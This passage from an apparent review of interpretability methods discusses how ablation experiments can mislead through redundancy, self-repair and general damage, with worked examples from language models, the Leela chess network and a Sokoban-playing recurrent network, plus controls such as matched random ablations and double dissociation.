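φ_A = ½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A, B}) − v({B})].

If parts A and B have both been removed, restoring A first raises the solve rate from 0 to 100%. Restoring A after B adds nothing. A's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 50 percentage points, and B's is the same.

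The table compares this network with two others that also solve nothing when both heads are removed. In the middle column, each head is responsible for half of the solved positions. In the last column, the network needs both heads on every position.

| Loss in percentage points | Either head is enough | Each head does half | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A only | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Cut B only | 0 | 50 | 100 |
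| Cut both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each head | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint loss minus the two single losses | +100 | 0 | −100 |

The last row shows whether the heads are redundant, which the Shapley values cannot show because they are the same in all three networks. A positive number in that row means each head compensates for the other, and a negative number means they depend on each other.

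Removing heads in pairs is not always enough, because if any one of three heads is sufficient, removing two of them does not reduce performance. For example, Ma and Rui redirected the rhyme in the large Gemma model by replacing the outputs of five heads together, but not by replacing any one alone.

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for a large network such as Leela, whose 360 heads form 2³⁶⁰ possible sets. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which heads are added. But in a random order, on average half of the other heads are missing when the experimenter measures what head A adds. Most of the measurements therefore come from a badly damaged network and are weak evidence of what A does in a network that plays well.

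### Compensation in language models

Researchers found compensation in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence that mentions two people, such as Mary and John, with the right name. Certain attention heads copy the name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had seemed to do little copied the name instead. They called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so might lead a network to learn redundant parts.

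McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output on each prompt with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance to the predicted token, both based on the token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability.

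- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit through the running total to which every part contributes.
- The total effect is how far the logit falls when the experimenter removes the layer and lets later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less harm than its direct effect alone would cause, even though removal could also disrupt later layers that use its output. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

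McGrath and colleagues illustrate two ways a total effect can be zero. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the output of an early part, normally u, and f is the output of a later part. In erasure, f = −x, so the later part always cancels the early one. In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. The table gives y for each possible ablation.

| Part set to zero | Output under erasure | Output under self-repair |
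|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | u |
| Early part | 0 | u |
| Later part | u | u |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the early part leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, this null result is accurate, because the early part has no influence on the final answer, even though it may compute something. Under self-repair, the null result is misleading, because the early part supplies the whole answer in the intact network. Removing both parts distinguishes the cases, because the output changes only under self-repair.

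In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several language models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The models showed some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

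Some of this compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before computing logits, a language model divides the running total by its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, which magnifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

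Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the total shrinks until S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the total most. Leela normalises its running total after every attention and feed-forward part, so the same effect could hide losses in the chess ablations.

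They trace another share of the compensation to neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often account for much of this cancellation on a given token, but they differ between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

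Backup heads may also have ordinary jobs. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads from the name-completion circuit copy names in other kinds of text. They tentatively suggest that many layers each reduce the error left by earlier layers. A later head could then copy the name whenever the running total still contains a signal that a name is needed. This would explain compensation without any special mechanism for responding to damage. However, some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, do not seem to have substitutes, which is evidence against this idea.

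### Counterweights that act before any cut

An ablation measures a later part's contribution at only one setting of the removed signal, so it cannot show whether that part switched on because the signal was gone or always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is proportional. They used a dose λ, which is +1 at a part's real activation, 0 at the midpoint between two opposite cases, and −1 at the activation from the opposite case.

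In the four language models that judge whether a statement is true or false, the researchers held the core, the one or two neurons that carry most of the effect on the verdict, at several doses. They measured how much each later direction, such as a single neuron, contributed to the right verdict. They defined a direction's contribution E as the amount by which the right answer's lead shrinks when they swap that direction's activation for the one from the opposite statement. Within the natural range of doses, they found

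E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core, and own is the direction's contribution when the core gives no signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the signal on. The values below are made up.

| Direction | own | γ | E at λ = +1 (intact) | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
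|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the verdict | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Counterweight that looks idle | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Relay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The direction in the middle row contributes nothing in the intact network but does contribute after the core's signal disappears, so it looks like a backup that switched on. Under the law, its contribution follows the same line throughout, and that line happens to cross zero at the intact network's value of λ. The amount of apparent repair also depends on the ablation. Moving from λ = +1 to λ = 0 raises the contribution by −γ, while swapping in the opposite activation raises it by −2γ. An experimenter using swaps would therefore report twice as much self-repair as one using a neutral replacement in the same network. Replacements at uncontrolled doses could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

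Across the four models, 68 of 81 directions that the core can influence had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 relays. Most of the other 13 had slopes near zero or narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range, which is hard to reconcile with parts that switch on only when the signal is gone. The weights alone provide further evidence, since directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not predict the slope's sign.

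The law describes one true/false judgement at a single answer token and the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues did not test planning, and they say it is still unclear how the result carries over to other tasks. They chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ in other parts of a model.

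They disagree with the earlier work about normalisation, finding that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The difference may come partly from the intervention, since removing a whole head usually shrinks the running total, while swapping a neuron's activation for the opposite one need not. They also found ordinary redundancy. In models with two core neurons, weakening both at low doses moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron was weakened, the other supplied part of the signal.

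If planning networks contain counterweights, a small drop after an ablation could mean something different from one caused by a backup. A counterweight reduces the influence of a look-ahead signal even in the intact network, so the small drop would correctly show that the chosen move depends little on the signal, but would understate how much look-ahead the network computes. With a backup, the move depends fully on the look-ahead information, and only ablating both the original part and its backup would show this.

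### Two look-ahead heads in the chess network

Sandmann and colleagues tested for redundancy between two heads of Leela's policy network, L12H12 and L13H3. Both can carry information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Since L13H3 is one layer later, it could still deliver that information after the link in L12H12 is cut.

The test used forgotten puzzles, in which the winning move is the network's top choice in a middle layer but not at the output. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square lowered the winning move's log odds by more than the 95th percentile of the effect of patching a random square. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching. From these they took the 2,068 in which the winning move was still the top choice after the second-last layer, and measured the effect at that layer.

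Cutting the L12H12 entry alone displaced the winning move in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also cutting the matching entry in L13H3 raised this to 44.4%. The control was to cut the largest other entry in each of the two heads. The double cut was repeated on all 3,781 forgotten puzzles with the winning move on top at that layer, whether or not patching had shown look-ahead.

| Puzzles | Number | Winning move loses top place: double cut | Winning move loses top place: control | Log odds fall by more than 1: double cut | Log odds fall by more than 1: control |
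|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead present | 2,068 | 44.4% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| All | 3,781 | 32.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 1.9% |

The two rows imply that the double cut displaced the winning move in only about 17% of the 1,713 puzzles outside the first group. Those puzzles either failed the patching test or were unsuitable for it. The double cut displaced the winning move most often in puzzles where a separate test had already found look-ahead, as expected if the two entries carry look-ahead information.

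Sandmann and colleagues conclude that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. Some puzzles survive the loss of one link but not of both, so the single cut is an underestimate. This does not show that L13H3 compensates, because the researchers report no matching figure for cutting L13H3 alone. Losing top place is also all-or-nothing, so two cuts together can displace a move even if neither head makes up for the other. For example, suppose the winning move scores 0.6 above its nearest rival, and each cut lowers its score by 0.4 regardless of the other. Either cut alone leaves the move in top place, but the two together displace it.

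To separate the explanations, an experimenter could measure the loss in log odds on each puzzle after cutting the link in L12H12 alone, in L13H3 alone, and in both. A joint loss larger than the sum of the single losses would be evidence of backup, while an equal loss would mean that the two effects add up. Some evidence suggests that L13H3 is not only a backup and contributes even when L12H12 is intact. Cutting its entry alone had a larger effect on the network's final output than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries.

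The law from the language-model study suggests a finer version of the test. An experimenter could scale the L12H12 entry down to zero in steps and measure, at each step, how much performance the network loses when L13H3's entry is also removed. If that loss grew linearly, L13H3 would be responding in proportion to the reduction. If it stayed flat until L12H12's signal had nearly gone and then jumped, L13H3 would be acting more like a switch.

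The information can also travel by other routes, so L12H17, another head that Cruz identified, is an obvious candidate for a triple cut. Its entry has an unusually large effect on the forgotten puzzles too.

### Plans that a recurrent network can rebuild

In a feedforward network, only later layers can compensate for an ablation, and they must do so within the same forward pass. A recurrent network such as the DRC has many more chances to compensate, because later ticks can rebuild an erased route from the board. In such a network, a stored plan and the ability to recompute it can each make up for the loss of the other.

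Stored plans and the computation that makes them are redundant in the same way as heads A and B. Suppose the network has a complete plan by the tenth move. Erasing the plan once may barely affect performance, because the network rebuilds it. Preventing the network from planning after that point may also have little effect, because it can follow the plan it has. An experimenter who tried only these two ablations could conclude that the network doesn't need either.

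| Ablation from the tenth move onwards | Stored plan | Ability to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the path channels once | lost | intact |
| Set the kernels that extend routes to zero | intact | lost |
| Erase the path channels once and set those kernels to zero | lost | lost |
| Erase the path channels at every tick | lost | mostly lost |

If the network can use either a stored plan or a new one, the first two ablations should do little damage and the last two should do a lot. The kernel ablation has to start after the plan has formed, because the network uses the same kernels to build the plan. Zeroing the kernels for the rest of the level would also stop the network from revising a bad route, so some of the damage might be unrelated to the stored plan.

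Repeated erasure changes no weights, but it has to cover every place where the plan could survive, including the cell state and both the short-term and long-term channels in all three layers. Otherwise, a null result may only mean that the ablation was incomplete.

An experimenter can also measure how quickly the plan returns. After erasing it once, they would hold the keeper still for several thinking steps and use a probe to check whether the route reappears. If it returns within one or two steps, an ablation that acts once per move gives the network time to repair much of the damage. If it takes ten steps, the network would have to act on an incomplete plan for several moves, and should solve fewer levels after a single erasure. Without this measurement, it is hard to know whether a harmless ablation removed something the network does not use or something it can replace before the next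 push.

A network that recomputes from the board is still looking ahead if it works out future moves. Recovery from a single erasure is therefore evidence against dependence on memory, but not against planning. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the older contents of all 59 path channels at every move, and the solve rate fell by more than half, even though the network could rebuild part of each route between erasures. This suggests that the network cannot rebuild everything it needs in that time.

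### Which parts to cut together

Since single cuts can miss redundancy, experimenters can try cutting combinations of parts, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Leela's 360 heads form 64,620 pairs and about 7.7 million triples. If no pair had any special effect, testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about 3,200 significant results by chance. In a recurrent network, the experimenter can also choose the ticks at which to erase something, which multiplies the number of tests.

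In a search over many pairs of parts, the pairs with the largest effects are the most likely to owe part of their effect to luck, so measuring them on the same puzzles exaggerates their importance. A stricter threshold reduces false findings but also hides weaker cases of real redundancy. It is more reliable to choose the pair on one set of puzzles and measure its effect on another, deciding before the second test to measure how much performance is lost from ablating each part alone and both together.

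A researcher can also narrow the search before ablating parts together. One way is to ablate a single head, record which later parts change their contribution, and test only those. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged, so the list would be short in a network that behaves the same way. Another way is to use the weights, as Ahmad and colleagues did, to find parts that read what the ablated part writes. In the chess network, Jenner and colleagues had already identified L12H12 as a carrier of look-ahead information, and Cruz had identified L13H3, so the double ablation tested a specific suspicion without searching thousands of pairs.

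## Telling lost look-ahead from general damage

While redundancy can make a part that does look-ahead seem unimportant, general damage can make an unrelated part seem essential to planning. The damage makes the network worse at everything, including positions that need foresight. Even slight damage can do this because small errors add up over a long level.

### Small errors in long levels

Suppose a Sokoban level needs 60 correct moves and any error loses it. A network that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves 0.999^60, or 94%, of such levels. If an ablation lowers its accuracy to 99%, it solves 0.99^60, or 55%. The solve rate falls by 39 percentage points although the ablation spoils fewer than one move in a hundred.

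| Correct moves needed | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 86% | 13 |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 23 |
| 60 | 94% | 55% | 39 |
| 120 | 89% | 30% | 59 |

The loss grows with the length of the level, even though the calculation includes no look-ahead. An experimenter who found that an ablation hurt performance most on long levels could easily mistake this pattern for lost planning.

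The same arithmetic applies to the Sokoban results. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the older contents of all the path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% of its original value. If every level took 60 moves and a mistake on any of them could lose the level, an extra error on 1.4% of moves would produce that drop. But most wrong moves in Sokoban are harmless, because the keeper can usually step back. If only ten of the 60 moves could lose the level, the network would have to get about 8% of those ten wrong, a much more serious impairment. Both cases would produce the same solve rate. State shift can also add further errors after the first.

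### Matched random ablations

A common control is to remove other parts at random and see whether the network does just as badly. Brain lesion studies use a similar control. *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus* (Hwang et al.) compared 20 patients with lesions in the thalamus to 42 with lesions of similar size elsewhere.

For a neural network, the simplest match is the number of parts, as in the comparison of 37 path channels with 37 non-path channels. Li and Subramani also match the type of part, so a control for a circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks contains the same number of each, drawn from outside the circuit. Written out, their necessity score is

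necessity = (accuracy without the control parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

If a model scores 90% intact, 75% without the control parts and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. The control can't always match the circuit exactly. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks, and one of its addition circuits uses about 24 of them, which leaves only about two for the control.

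Ablating two sets of equal size can also disturb the network by very different amounts. An experimenter can correct for this by scaling a random change to the same magnitude as the real one, as Bush and colleagues did with the vectors they wrote into a Sokoban network. But most random changes may have little effect on later layers. The control could then be too weak, and the real ablation would look special only because it changed something the network uses.

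A stricter approach is to add noise to random channels, increasing it until the network chooses wrong moves in ordinary play as often as it does under the real ablation. If the real ablation then did clearly more harm than the noise on positions that need foresight, general damage would be a poor explanation. The comparison needs many random sets of channels, since any one set may include channels that carry plans.

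Comparing ablations that do equal harm in ordinary play can still mislead. For example, removing a channel that carries information across the board in a single step might lower performance a little in ordinary play and a lot in levels where the boxes start far from their targets. Those levels may also need more look-ahead, so the ablation would appear to damage look-ahead when it had only slowed the spread of information.

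### Necessary parts that are not specific

A part can pass the random control because every task depends on it. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks in five language models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true/false logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

A task's circuit consists of the parts of the model that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of 1,000 examples. Importance was estimated with two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), both of which use gradients to approximate the effect of patching each part. Each task's circuit was then set to zero, and accuracy was measured on all six tasks.

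The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy no more than removing another task's circuit does on average.

| Parts in the circuit | Estimation method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
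| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

In the first row, removing a task's circuit hurt that task far more than removing random parts did, but removing another task's circuit hurt it almost exactly as much. The circuits overlap heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six share 17 parts, of which 14 are feed-forward blocks. Removing only the parts that one circuit did not share with another usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when other tasks lost 25%.

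Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but removing them still harmed other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour and science tasks. Removing another task's neurons eliminated 26% to 31% of accuracy on the same tasks. Under mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for the larger parts and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

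The estimation method also strongly affected which circuits were found. For circuits made of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

None of the six tasks involves planning, and the models are small, so these figures cannot be applied to look-ahead in a chess or Sokoban network. They do show how much necessity and specificity can differ. The Sokoban comparison between path and non-path channels resembles a necessity test. To show that path channels are specific to look-ahead, an experimenter would also need to test them on positions that don't require look-ahead.

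In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that recurred across name-completion examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Removing a fixed set of parts can therefore miss a computation that uses different parts on different inputs. The chess ablations avoid this problem because the experimenters choose the attention entry separately for each puzzle.

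### Positions that need no look-ahead

If an ablation removes only look-ahead, the network should play as well as before wherever a heuristic is enough. The best positions for checking this differ in a single detail from ones that require look-ahead. In the small level from the first section, pushing box A straight onto target 1 is a mistake because box B is still in the corridor. If B starts one square further right, already on target 2, and nothing else changes, the same push solves the level.

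If an ablation removes look-ahead, the network should fail the first board and still solve the second. However, a ceiling effect can produce the same pattern when the second board is easier. Suppose the intact network gives the correct move a probability of 70% on the first board and 99.9% on the second, and an ablation lowers the log odds by 3 on both. The probability falls to 10% on the first board and 98% on the second. The network now nearly always fails the first board and still solves the second, even though the damage is the same size on both.

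Comparing log odds instead of solve rates avoids this illusion, as does choosing easy positions on which the intact network is equally unsure. With either method, the ablation may still have removed something other than look-ahead, because the network may solve the difficult board with a heuristic such as "never plug a corridor that has a box in it". Removing this rule would hurt performance on the difficult board but not on the easy one. Testing several kinds of trap, including some absent from the training levels, would make a lost rule a less likely explanation.

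Floor effects also hide damage, because a score near chance has little room to fall. Li and Subramani's models answered between 57% and 88% of the true/false logic questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. An ablation could remove all of a model's ability to answer these questions and lower a score of 57% by only seven points. If the comparison task is near the floor, an ablation that harms every ability will look selective.

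### Harm that grows with depth

Look-ahead is naturally measured by the number of moves between a decision and the consequence that makes it right or wrong. If an ablation shortens look-ahead from five moves to two, the network should still decide correctly when that consequence is up to two moves away, but fail when it is three or more moves away. General damage would not normally create such a boundary.

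As the arithmetic above shows, solution length is a poor measure of look-ahead depth. A long corridor can take 40 moves with nothing to decide, while a four-move chess combination may depend on its last move. Extra thinking steps helped the DRC most on Sokoban levels with longer solutions, but this pattern could also come from a small, uniform gain in accuracy per move, which would help long levels most. An experimenter can remove the effect of length by testing single decisions and sorting them by how far away the relevant consequence is.

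Whether harm grows with depth can also depend on how the experimenter measures it. These figures are made up.

| Depth of the consequence | Solved before ablation | Solved after ablation | Loss in percentage points | Share of solved positions lost | Loss in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 90% | 85% | 5 | 6% | 0.46 |
| 3 moves | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 5 moves | 10% | 5% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

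In percentage points, the ablation loss is largest for the middle-depth group and equal for the other two. As a share of the positions the intact network solves, the loss rises with depth and then stays level. The intact network solves so few of the deepest positions that its score cannot fall far, and a heuristic may happen to get those few right. A claim about depth is therefore safest when the intact network does well at every depth tested.

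Deeper positions tend to be harder in other ways, with more pieces involved or smaller differences between good and bad moves. A matched random ablation would reveal this, because it would also do more harm at greater depth. The evidence for look-ahead would be stronger if the gap between the targeted and random ablations widened as the consequences of a move got further away.

### Predicting the error

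The tests so far measure how often the network fails, but how it fails can also help distinguish lost look-ahead from general damage. A network that has lost look-ahead but kept its heuristics should make the move that looks best in the short term. In the small level, it should push A onto target 1 rather than walk in circles or push at a wall. In chess, it should decline a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, because the move loses a piece and the network no longer takes the later checkmate into account.

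The experimenter has to predict the error before running the ablation, then compare how often it occurs with chance. A Sokoban keeper has four possible moves, so if one is right and one is the greedy push, a third of random errors would be greedy. In chess, the predicted error could be the move chosen by the weaker network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter their puzzles. If cutting a link removed only look-ahead, Leela might often choose that move.

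Greedy errors would still be ambiguous if the network's strongest habits survived general damage better than its subtler abilities. Random noise might overwhelm a faint signal against a push but leave the strong preference for it intact. The network would then make that push under almost any ablation. The useful comparison is again with a random ablation that does equal harm. If both ablations produce mostly greedy errors, those errors are better evidence about the network's habits than about the role of the ablated part.

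Some failures of look-ahead will also not fit the prediction. A network might still look ahead but misjudge one square, and so choose a move that no simple rule would suggest. A network can also make an unambitious move after its middle layers have found the winning one, as Leela does on its forgotten puzzles because its late layers favour safe play.

### Double dissociation

When an ablation hurts one task and not another, researchers call the result a single dissociation. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that this result cannot show whether the damage is specific or general, since the second task may be easier. A double dissociation adds a second part whose ablation hurts the second task and not the first. The table shows an example for a Sokoban network, again with made-up solve rates.

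| Part removed | Positions that need look-ahead | Positions that heuristics solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| Part P | 40% | 93% |
| Part Q | 87% | 55% |

Removing Q hurts positions that don't need look-ahead more than positions that do. If removing P caused only general damage, and look-ahead positions were more sensitive to damage, then removing Q should also hurt look-ahead positions more. No single ranking of the two tasks by difficulty can therefore explain both rows. Researchers usually infer from such a table that P and Q serve separate functions.

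But one mechanism can produce the whole pattern. Suppose a network pushes a box onto a target whenever a total score is positive. Another part of the network supplies a cue of +1 if the push is good and −1 if it is a trap. P always adds −3 to the score and Q always adds +3, so they normally cancel.

| Part removed | Score when the push is good | Score when the push is a trap | What the network does |
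|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 | right on both |
| P | +4 | +2 | always pushes, so it falls into the trap |
| Q | −2 | −4 | never pushes, so it misses the good push |
| P and Q | +1 | −1 | right on both |

Removing P ruins performance on the traps but not on the good pushes, and removing Q does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet P and Q are constants that carry no information about the board. The predicted-error test also misses the problem, because the network without P makes exactly the greedy mistake expected of a network that has lost look-ahead. Mean ablation would expose the problem, since replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. So would removing both parts, because performance returns to normal.

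A second brain injury can partly restore a lost ability in much the same way. In the Sprague effect, which Zavaglia and colleagues describe, damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs an animal's vision, and a second lesion, to the superior colliculus on the other side, partly restores it. A researcher who saw only the first lesion's effect would conclude that the damaged cortex was necessary for the lost ability. *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* reproduces such effects in models of how animals orient towards a target, and uses the models to explain why single and double dissociations are unreliable.

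Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested the usual reasoning from lesions to function on a simulation of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They damaged one element at a time, calculated how activity fell elsewhere, and asked what a researcher would infer. Every conventional form of inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. Damage in one place reduces activity in others, so the impaired behaviour may depend on an undamaged structure. However, in a simple network whose connections they knew, a more formal method recovered which structures contributed to which functions. They consider knowledge of the connections necessary but not sufficient for such inferences.

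Single removals are unreliable even in a neural network, where experimenters know every connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts of a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scores 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing a connection from one neuron to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection or neuron. Yet removing that neuron with all 11 of its connections, including this one, had little effect. The neuron apparently harmed the network's play only when it lost its own feedback while it remained in the network. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many combinations of parts and computed Shapley values, the same neuron ranked as the most important.

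The choice of tasks can make an ablation test misleading, as can the choice of parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect when removed, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two.

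Some transistors were necessary for just one game, so a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and one needed only for Space Invaders would form a double dissociation. But engineers designed this chip, so we know that none of its transistors is dedicated to a particular game. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game needs and another does not. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and expect that it would not apply to other games.

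They explain that each game uses many operations at once, and suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Difficult Sokoban levels have the same weakness. These levels may differ from easy ones in the number of boxes, the distances between them and the length of the solution, as well as in the need for foresight, so a part that is necessary only for the difficult levels could be needed for any of these reasons. Boards that differ only in the position of one box come closer to isolating one operation.

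### Controls in the Sokoban and chess studies

The table summarises the controls in the main ablation experiments on the two games.

| Control | Sokoban path channels | Chess attention links |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts, matched for number | yes, with 37 channels in each group | exceeded, since the control cut the head's 4,095 other entries; other experiments used a random square |
| Parts matched for the size of the change | no | partly, in Sandmann and colleagues' cut of the largest other entry |
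| Random ablation matched for overall harm | no | no |
| Positions that need no look-ahead | no | no |
| Harm by depth of look-ahead | no | partly, in Cruz's patching of the third, fifth and seventh moves |
| Predicted errors | partly, in one purpose-built level | no |
| Double dissociation | no | partly, between types of piece |

The Sokoban entry for predicted errors is the kernel experiment on two rival routes, which measured activations rather than moves. The effect of the cache ablation was measured only by a single solve rate for medium levels, so we can't tell which levels the network could no longer solve or what mistakes caused the failures.

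The chess studies control better for general damage, partly because each intervention is so small. The entry in the double-dissociation row comes from Jenner and colleagues, who blocked piece-movement heads and found that only the heads for the type of piece making the third move mattered much. General damage could hardly produce this result, but the dissociation is between types of piece, not between look-ahead and heuristics.

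The largest gap in both games is the lack of tests on easy positions, although suitable positions already exist. Jenner and colleagues discarded most of their 900,000 puzzles because a much weaker network could solve them. They could cut the same attention entry in those puzzles and compare the loss in log odds, using only puzzles on which Leela was no more confident than on the difficult ones. For Sokoban, the unfiltered Boxoban levels could provide the easy positions, since a network with no memory and little depth solves about 95% of them. The path-channel ablation would have to be run on single decisions, so that small losses of accuracy did not accumulate over a level.
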